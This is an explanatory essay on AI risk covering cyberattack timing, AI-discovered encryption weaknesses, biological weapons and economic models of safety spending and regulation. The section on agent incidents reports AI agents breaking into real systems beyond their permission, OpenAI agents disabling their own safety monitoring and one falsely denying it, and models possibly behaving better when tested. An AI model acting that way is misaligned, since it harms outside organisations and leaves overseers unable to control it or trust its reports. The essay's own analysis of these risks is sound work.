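The main objection to these warnings is that defenders can use the same models. A software company can use a model to find and fix many flaws in a program before selling it, and banks already use AI to detect intruders and fraud. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter on cyber defence. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes their view that AI is "already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years".

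In the long run, that could favour defence. A program has a limited number of flaws, and once its maker has fixed one, attackers cannot use it against anyone who installs the fix. But according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the companies that signed the letter also warned that hospitals, water plants and other organisations had only months to prepare. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had issued a similar warning in June. Its statement said, "The timeline is not years, it is months," according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

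After defenders find a flaw, someone has to write and test a fix, and every user has to install it, often on machines that cannot stop during working hours. The IMF believes this gives attackers the advantage.

Suppose attackers would need 100 days to find a certain software flaw, and the software's maker would need 80. The maker then takes 10 days to write a fix and its customers take 30 days to install it, so they are safe on day 120, after 20 days of exposure. If AI makes both sides ten times faster at finding flaws, the maker finds this one on day 8 and the attackers find it on day 10. But writing and installing the fix still takes 40 days, so customers are not safe until day 48. Their exposure has grown from 20 days to 38, even though AI sped up both sides' searches equally.

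If the maker gets the model 60 days before the attackers do, the attackers find the flaw on day 70, when customers have already been safe for 22 days. Faster installation would also help. If customers took two days to install the fix instead of 30, they would be safe on day 20, and their exposure would fall to 10 days even without a head start.

Developers have begun to give defenders this head start when they release models. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI offered trusted defenders a restricted cyber version of GPT-5.5. The head start ends when attackers get a comparable model, whether through a leak, a rival's release or an open-weight model, which its developer cannot withdraw once it is released. The IMF doubts that temporary containment can replace lasting defences.

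Access to a model that finds software flaws does little for an organisation that cannot fix them. A large bank with a security team may install a fix overnight, while a small hospital may depend on a supplier that no longer updates its equipment. AI could therefore make the best-protected organisations safer and leave others more exposed, and attacks on shared infrastructure may begin at those more exposed organisations. The time each sector takes to install urgent fixes would be a better guide to the balance between attackers and defenders than the number of flaws that models discover.

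### Weaknesses in widely used encryption

A flaw in an encryption method takes far longer to fix than an error in one company's program. Banks, websites and armed forces protect their messages with mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, a common encryption method, relies on the fact that anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering the primes from the product is impractical for ordinary computers if the numbers are large enough. A mathematical shortcut for solving such a problem would weaken every program that relied on it, and the lasting remedy would be to replace the method everywhere.

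On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding the names of the affected algorithms, the methods they used and the exact dates of the discoveries. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

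The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards agency. These newer standards use different mathematics, which cryptographers chose to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to these standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027 and to move critical systems earlier.

Outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are without the details. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in July, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), that anyone can run the code for an attack that breaks a system completely and see that it works, but that experts may have to check the mathematics closely when an attack only makes an existing one faster. In this case, outsiders must rely on people who have seen the details. One of them, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer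 of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

Reports differ on which encryption is affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem covers "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, December 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Both could be right, because a discovery can make an attack easier while leaving it impractical. The experts consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings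 spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still told businesses to move quickly.

Government agencies also gave mixed signals about urgency. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency responsible for codes and electronic spying, said in a joint statement with two other agencies that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). An executive order from June had already required the most important US systems to start using these methods for some purposes by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031, and set 2035 as the final date for agencies.

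Britain kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems must move by the end of 2030. The NCSC urged organisations to act quickly in line with it, and Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines "aren't optional". He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 percent of British internet traffic.

Changing encryption soon makes sense even if the threat is years away, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. A government that changes its encryption in 2030 protects the messages it sends from then on, but not those a foreign intelligence service copied in 2026. Diplomatic cables and medical records can still do harm after ten years, while bank payments usually cannot, which helps explain why officials worry more about military networks than about household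 accounts.

There are also doubts about the newer methods. Days before the warnings, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum standards. The company said the work had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. This research is separate from the undisclosed weaknesses, and the NSA left its lattice-based standards unchanged. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness is best measured by agility, meaning how easily an organisation can replace one algorithm with another.

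Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview in July to seriously weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and to improve an attack on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither result affected any system in use. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that AI could hardly have become good at code-breaking at a better time, because the world was already changing its encryption and could test new methods before relying on them. He said this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptographers use. The December findings fit his argument less well because they concern methods already in use, but defenders found the weaknesses and a replacement was ready.

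### AI agents that break into real systems

AI agents can themselves attack systems. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In June one agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). In July OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

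In two further cases, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, which it called potentially "benign", but said that it had no satisfying explanation. An agent that treats a safeguard as an obstacle to finishing its task can be dangerous even if it does not want power.

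Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security tests built by the same partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of model activity. The fourth was in records that the search had missed. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

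Four cases in 481 million records is not a failure rate, because the model probably had no opportunity to reach a real system in most of those records. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, asked a later model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But it was working on a hacking task without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to generally available models, so ordinary customers should expect a much lower rate.

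The known incidents fall far short of a systemic failure, though several of the tests affected outsiders. The delays in Australia and at Hugging Face also matter, because an agent can work faster than the people meant to stop it. Limiting the damage a single breach can do also helps. A hospital that separates its patient records from its other systems, for example, has some protection against an intruder, whether a criminal or a laboratory's agent.

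In September the US Senate held a hearing on "rogue AI". Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, urged policymakers to work from reliable facts about what people have observed. Painter is president of METR, a research group that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI models. Most of the facts still come from AI companies, so a company that searches hard for problems and publishes everything it finds can look worse than one that does neither.

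### What reviewers and employees have found

METR has also examined whether a developer's reassurances are justified. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was low as of July. It reasoned that its models probably could not carry out elaborate schemes in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably catch some of the remaining cases. It also listed limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes and behave better in them.

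Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that the company left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed to another disclosure, about agents that had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions.

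Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access to internal data for a second review in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If models speed up the development of their successors, people have less time to test each new model.

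Reassurances based on AI's limited capabilities hold only while those capabilities stay limited. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026), draws on accounts given in November by more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

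These sources are anonymous and may be more worried than colleagues who did not speak to a reporter, but they are among the few people who could have seen the models. Their account is consistent with METR's, which concerned models from July. It suggests that the main reason for METR's reassurance was disappearing within months, though only an independent examination of the newer models could confirm that.

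OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Employees could still give an internal model important work, and thieves could still try to steal it. Keeping the strongest models private would also deprive outside defenders of the best tools for finding flaws, unless the developers looked for flaws on their behalf, as they did with encryption.

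### Biological weapons

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found weaker evidence on biological weapons than on cyberattacks. Anthropic treats chemical and biological weapons as one of three routes to catastrophe in its August report, and it revised its threshold for models that could help develop new weapons of these types. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this part of the report as less formalised than the part on misalignment. A model that answers difficult biology questions has useful knowledge, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which a written test doesn't measure.

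Experiments are also poorly suited to detecting small increases in a very rare ability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people want to make a biological weapon and one in 1,000 of them could do it, which is ten people. If a model raises the proportion to two in 1,000, the number of capable attackers doubles to 20. Researchers who tested a harmless version of the task on 200 volunteers with the model and 200 without it would expect 0.4 successes in the first group and 0.2 in the second. They would most likely see none in either group, so a reassuring result would be only weak evidence that the danger is low.

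The absence of a known attack is weak evidence that AI has not raised the risk, because such attacks would be rare even if AI had made them twice as likely. But this uncertainty does not show that AI has made them more likely. Lack of practical skill may be such a large obstacle that better advice hardly helps.

Defence is slower in biology than in software. A company can send a security fix to millions of computers overnight, whereas a new vaccine needs trials and factories, and people have to agree to take it. This strengthens the case for checking purchases of dangerous materials and controlling access to the most capable models, but such controls can also obstruct the scientists who develop vaccines. Anthropic responded by releasing one model in two forms, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards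 and is generally available, while biomedical and cybersecurity organisations can apply for Mythos.

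## How much mitigation is worth paying for

Governments already decide how much to spend on preventing deaths from car crashes and polluted air, and some economists have applied the same method to AI. They mostly study the worst case, human extinction, and ask what people would give up to make it less likely. Their answers range from nothing to most of a country's income, depending on a few assumptions.

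### How much risk faster growth could justify

Stanford economist Charles Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024) how large a risk of extinction society should accept in return for much faster growth. In his simplest example, which uses illustrative numbers, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone.

Comparing the gain with the danger requires putting a dollar value on life. US agencies value small reductions in the risk of death using a figure called the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The agencies use roughly that figure. For someone with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times what an average American consumes in a year.

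Running the AI for another year therefore costs 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of a year's consumption, and brings a gain of 10 percent, so society should go ahead. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the cost would be 12 percent and society should stop at once.

Even at 1 percent, society should eventually stop, because richer people have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another purchase. In the example, society should stop when the value of a year of life has risen from six years' consumption to ten. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society would then run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times as rich, at a total extinction risk of 33 percent. With a coefficient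 of 2, each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before. Society would then stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, at a total risk of 4 percent.

With a coefficient of 2, well-being also has a ceiling. On Jones's figures, unlimited wealth would make an average American only about a sixth better off than today, so it justifies little risk. Poorer people are further from the ceiling, so they would accept more risk than rich people.

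Jones then considers a society that can either keep growing safely at 2 percent a year or adopt AI and face a one-time risk of extinction. He calculates the largest risk worth taking for each of three possible rewards.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
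| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column shows how much living longer matters. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life do not lose value the way extra goods do. Someone who cares only about expected years of life would be indifferent between a certain 100 years and an even chance of 200 years or none. If AI could cure cancer and heart disease, even cautious people might accept a one-in-four chance of disaster. Giving more weight to future generations can push the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because they would live longer too.

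These cut-offs apply only if society must take the gamble now or never. Jones acknowledges that safety work or a delay might reduce the risk first, and he has since asked whether narrower AI built for medical research could bring some of the benefits without the danger. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and they would set lower cut-offs.

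Growiec and Prettner (2026) find an even wider range in *The Economics of p(doom)*. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They assume that AI takes over most important decisions and raises growth to 30 percent a year, and that society discounts the future by 3 percent a year. With a coefficient of 1, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45 percent. The limit falls to 0.28 percent with their preferred coefficient of 1.5, and to about 0.001 percent with a coefficient of 2.

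Part of this steep fall comes from how Growiec and Prettner value being alive. Jones fits his model to the $10 million per life that agencies use, whereas they measure consumption against the bare minimum for survival. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would mean a person could live on roughly a dollar a year. With a coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. People who valued life that highly would rarely accept the risk of driving to work, so the 0.28 percent limit is probably much too strict. In both papers, though, the answer depends heavily on risk aversion.

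Growiec and Prettner add that the decision may rest with a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, who seem unusually willing to take risks. These leaders could accept a gamble that most of the people it affects would consider reckless.

### The comparison with Covid-19

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway and asks what society should pay to make it safer. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and cut back their economic activity enough to lose nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so Jones suggests giving up a similar share of GDP could be worthwhile.

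He is cautious about the comparison because the pandemic was fairly short and nobody showed that 4 percent was the right amount to lose. In 2020, he and two colleagues used an early mortality estimate of 0.44 percent to estimate that society would have paid as much as 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

Officials could also count Covid deaths every day, while estimates of AI risk are forecasts of something that has never happened. People who stayed at home protected themselves directly, but someone who pays for AI safety research gets only a tiny share of the protection, which is the externality problem again. The pandemic shows that people will give up a lot to avoid a small risk of death, at least when they can see the danger and know what to do about it.

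### A rule for spending

Jones's rule compares the last dollar spent on safety with the same dollar spent on consumption. Suppose a society has income *y*, spends *x* on mitigation and consumes the rest, *c*. Spending more lowers the risk of extinction, δ. Society should keep spending until one more dollar would do equal good either way:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the well-being that people lose by consuming one dollar less. On the right, −δ′(x) is the amount by which that dollar reduces the risk, and βV is the present value of the life that people would keep by surviving. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing them by u′(c) × c turns this into a rule about shares of income:

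s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here *s* is the share of income spent on mitigation, so the left side is mitigation spending divided by consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The last term, *v*, is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones tries the rule with figures he considers cautious. He sets δ at 1 percent and η at 0.01, so that 1 percent more spending would cut a 1 percent risk to 0.9999 percent. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, and $10 million is about 180 times that, so *v* is 180. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. When *s* is this small, s/(1 − s) is almost the same as *s*, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of its income.

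This calculation counts only people alive today, and any concern for future generations would raise the answer. The three terms also depend on one another, because the more a society has already spent, the less risk remains and the less another dollar is likely to achieve.

### From 40 percent of GDP to 15.8 percent

In the baseline case of Jones's fuller model, the risk is 1 percent, it arrives in ten years, and mitigation can remove at most half of it. Jones explains in slides from August 2025 that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the total risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

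He first uses a shortcut to estimate the best amount to spend, starting from what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk. A 40-year-old will have 30 years left when the danger arrives, not 40, and after discounting, those years are worth about 120 years of consumption. Removing half of a 1 percent risk is therefore worth 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 60 percent of a year's GDP. He then subtracts 1/(ξT) to account for the spending's limited effectiveness, where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (half) and T is the number of years of spending (ten). The adjustment is 1/(0.5 × 10), or 20 percent, which leaves 40 percent of GDP.

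With the shortcut, every dollar counts as being as useful as the first and as easy to give up. That is a fair approximation for small sums, but 40 percent of GDP for ten years is four years' worth of GDP. Spending one year's worth halves the removable risk, so the last dollar would reduce risk only a sixteenth as much as the first. People living on 60 percent of their income would also miss that dollar almost three times as much. When Jones solves the model without the shortcut, the best share of GDP to spend falls to 15.8 percent and the remaining risk is 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the shortcut gives about 10 percent of GDP and the full solution gives 8.3 percent, a smaller gap because the sums are smaller.

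Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. In the baseline case, optimal spending would fall to zero if spending were a fifth as effective or if the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

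These figures are the same in Jones's January 2025 draft and the March version for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), but he interpreted them more cautiously in March. He wrote in January that spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP was "likely optimal", and in March that it "could be optimal".

### A check in dollars

The shares from the full model look far too high. At baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per American, lowers each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, so Americans would pay more than three times what the protection is worth to them. The first dollars spent buy somewhat more protection than the average dollar, but that protection is still worth less than it costs.

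Spending 15.8 percent of GDP each year for ten years would cost more than one and a half years' GDP, but by Jones's own estimate, removing all of the removable risk is worth only 60 percent of one year's GDP.

The cause appears to be a mismatch in time units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption and lets society spend for ten years, but his equation includes only one year of lost consumption. If it included all ten, the best amount to spend would be zero at baseline and in many more of the simulations. The 1.8 percent in the simpler example would be a share of one year's income, which spread over ten years is about 0.18 percent a year, or roughly $54 billion a year for the United States. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still writes that at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considered.

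A simpler calculation in his introduction avoids the problem. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, a little over 5 percent of GDP per person. But this is the most that people should pay for complete protection, which is not available.

Mitigation could still be worth the money. Jones's baseline assumes that removing a quarter of the risk takes a full year's GDP, which is pessimistic. The first few billion dollars might achieve far more if spent on the best projects. In the August slides, Jones called spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1 percent of US GDP, straightforward to justify. Over ten years this would come to $1 trillion, or about $3,000 per American. At $10 million per life, the benefit would match the cost if the programme lowered each person's risk of death by 0.03 percentage points, for example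 from 1 percent to 0.97 percent.

The same test applies to disasters well short of extinction. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an AI-assisted attack kills 1 percent of the population. Each person's risk of death is then 0.1 percent, and eliminating it would be worth $10,000 per person. A government can therefore have good reason to pay for mitigation even if it considers extinction far-fetched.

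### When faster growth lowers the risk

Faster growth has so far brought more danger, but *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that over the long run it often brings less. The paper adds up the hazard, the chance per year that a catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet, over all future years. A society that already has dangerous technology does not become safe by stopping growth. It still faces the hazard every year, and if the hazard never falls, a catastrophe is eventually certain.

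Suppose a society must pass through a dangerous stage, after which better technology makes it safe. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 percent a year and the stage lasts 40 years, the total chance is about 18 percent. If all technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 20 years and the total chance falls to about 10 percent. Faster progress may bring a higher annual risk sooner, which alarms people at the time, but society spends less time exposed to it.

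Their second reason is that as people grow richer, they give up less well-being by paying for safety and have a better future to protect. The hazard may therefore rise while a society is poor and fall once it is rich, as some kinds of pollution have done. Even expecting faster growth can make a society more careful today, because it has more to lose. In a December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

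The argument is weaker when the danger comes from developing each new technology rather than from living with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this case to Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger faster does not change the total risk from a given number of pulls, but stopping lowers it. If haste makes developing each technology more dangerous, faster development raises the total risk.

They also say that their first result holds only when every technology that affects the risk speeds up together. In their example, faster vaccine research combined with slower research on engineering pathogens could do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research. For AI, this means that growth in general may be good for safety, while a rush to build more capable models is not if research on controlling them lags behind.

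Their second reason depends on governments spending new wealth on safety. In a forum discussion of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that fear of falling behind a rival can drive countries to take risks no matter how rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that extreme enough policy failures could reverse their conclusion.

### What nobody has measured

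All of these calculations depend on estimates of the risk, and those estimates are opinions. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. People who know how to build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects on civilisation.

Individual estimates vary even more. Growiec and Prettner list several that the campaign group PauseAI collected. The computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the probability of catastrophe below 0.01 percent, and a group of forecasters with strong track records puts it at 0.38 percent. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, put it at 20 and 50 percent respectively. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction, puts it above 95 percent.

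If LeCun is right, the $1 trillion programme would not be worth its cost even if it removed all of the risk. To justify the spending, it would have to remove about 8 percent of the risk on the forecasters' estimate, and less than a thousandth on Hinton's. People who agree about the value of life can therefore disagree widely about the budget because their estimates of the risk differ.

The effect of spending is at least as uncertain. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Road-safety officials can compare deaths before and after a seat-belt law. AI researchers can measure whether a new training method makes a model behave better in tests, but they don't know how much that improvement lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Jones's figure of 0.01 for effectiveness is only a value he finds plausible.

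A large optimal budget also does not show that there are useful projects to spend it on, and Jones leaves open what the money should buy. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Jones's work, under the post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (orders of magnitude), one commenter was very concerned about what $100 billion a year would do, having noticed that many people in the field accuse one another of making the danger worse. Experienced researchers are also scarce, so much of a sudden increase in funding might at first go into higher salaries.

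Some defences, such as replacing outdated hospital equipment and changing encryption, could probably put more money to use soon. They would be useful even if the worst forecasts about AI were wrong, but would do less against a model that its developer could not control.

Slowing AI development is another form of mitigation, and it needs no new projects. The country would get the benefits of AI later, much as it gave up economic activity to protect people from Covid-19. If AI would have saved lives in the meantime, the calculation should include those lives too.

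### How much the world spends now

There seems to be no reliable current figure for total spending on AI safety. Growiec and Prettner rely on estimates that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020 and that about 400 people worked on the problem in 2022. Both estimates are too old to describe 2026, and Growiec and Prettner expect the number of researchers has grown since. They also cite an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, but that share does not measure spending.

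Current total spending on AI safety would be hard to define and hard to find. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests reduces the risk of misuse, but it also makes businesses more willing to buy the product. Monitoring AI agents protects both the public and the company's own computers. One accountant might count all of this work, and another almost none of it.

Mitigation spending would have to be 2,000 times its 2020 level to reach the $100 billion a year that Jones considers easy to justify. That is about a tenth of what analysts expect hyperscalers alone to spend on buildings and equipment in 2028, so the industry could afford it if it had a reason to. Growiec and Prettner call the present underinvestment "colossal". They are probably right that spending is too low if the risk is anywhere near 1 percent and the next few billion dollars would remove even a small part of it, but the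 2020 figure is too old to show how large the shortfall is today.

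## When to slow down if the danger is unknown

Jones's spending rule needs an estimate of the danger, and experts' estimates differ enormously. A government that cannot tell which estimate is right may prefer to go slowly while it finds out. Whether that is sensible depends mainly on whether people could undo the damage and whether they learn about the danger by waiting or by using AI.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

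An example with invented numbers shows why irreversible damage matters. Suppose a new technology has a 90 percent chance of bringing $100 billion of benefits, $5 billion of them in the first year, and a 10 percent chance of doing $500 billion of damage. Adopting it at once is worth $40 billion on average. But if researchers will know within a year whether it is dangerous, waiting is worth $85.5 billion, because society loses only the first year's benefits and avoids the damage. If people could instead abandon a dangerous technology after a year, with only $25 billion of damage done, adopting it at once would be worth $87.5 billion, slightly more than waiting.

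Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study the irreversible case in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology speeds up growth in many industries but may prove harmful, and some industries that have adopted it may be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is then to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as years pass without a disaster. If the possible damage grows with the technology's power, a technology that improves faster can call for slower adoption, because society has more to lose by committing too early. Companies that do not bear all the damage adopt too quickly.

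The economist Joshua Gans reached a different conclusion in 2025 by assuming that regulators learn which harms are serious only when people use AI. In the example, a year's delay would lose $4.5 billion of expected benefits and leave society knowing no more about the danger. Gans finds that such learning generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. His argument also supports small trials. A year's trial with 1 percent of users would cause at most $5 billion of damage and would let everyone else learn about the danger.

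AI fits both models, depending on the harm. Economists could not have found the gap in young Americans' employment before firms began to use language models, and a government can still limit or subsidise that use later. But releasing an open-weight model is irreversible, and a trial among 1 percent of users does not limit the damage from a model that escapes its developer's control, because one copy may be enough to cause it. Gans's case for speed is therefore strongest for ordinary uses of models that a developer can switch off, and weakest for the dangers that most worry advocates of a slowdown.

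### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Regulators rarely know how a company learns about its own technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a policy that works well despite this. In their model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and it can never scale back down. Both time and use can provide evidence about which it is, and the company always knows at least as much as the regulator. The company also gives too little weight to harm to society, or gains more than society does if the technology succeeds.

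The regulator can use taxes, caps or any mix of the two, and it judges each policy by the worst result any such company could produce. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy has a better worst case than an adaptive speed limit. Under this limit, the regulator uses only its own evidence to work out how far it would scale up the technology at each date if it ran the company, and forbids the company to go further. Reassuring evidence raises the cap, and alarming evidence stops it from rising.

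Their proof starts from the case in which the company has no private knowledge. The regulator's best possible outcome is then the one it would get by running the company itself, and a company that expands right up to the cap produces that outcome. A better-informed company may choose to stay below the cap. Because it is keener to expand than society is, any reason strong enough to make it hold back is also strong enough for society to want it to. The cap therefore never does worse than the regulator's own plan, and it sometimes does better. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow at every later date, so it does not depend on promises that a future government might break. This second result requires a finite number of technology levels.

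The theorem assumes a very capable regulator that wants what is best for society and knows how much society would gain or lose at every level of the technology, in both the good case and the bad one. The regulator and the company start with the same probability that the technology is harmful. The regulator can see exactly how far the company has scaled up, and it can enforce an absolute cap. The theorem also assumes that there is only one company, with no foreign rival. The guarantee also doesn't rule out catastrophe, because it concerns average results given what the regulator believes. If the regulator starts with a badly mistaken probability, it will set the wrong cap.

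The regulator must also keep up with the evidence. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A legislature that revised its cap every three years would get little of the benefit of an adaptive limit, so the theorem supports giving an agency the power to adjust a limit more than it supports writing any particular limit into a statute.

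### Gan's model of an AI laboratory

Waiting can also give researchers time to make AI safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention this only as an extension, but Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, focuses on it. He asks what a regulator could promise without knowing how productive safety research is. In his model, a laboratory running at full speed uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research to build stronger models, and 5 percent for safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

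The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The catastrophe that Gan considers is a permanent loss of human control, and its hazard at any moment is:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here *F* is the capability of the best model, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The danger of having a model that capable in use for a month is h(F), and the danger of each step towards a stronger one is k(F). Each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves the danger from the current model and all later ones.

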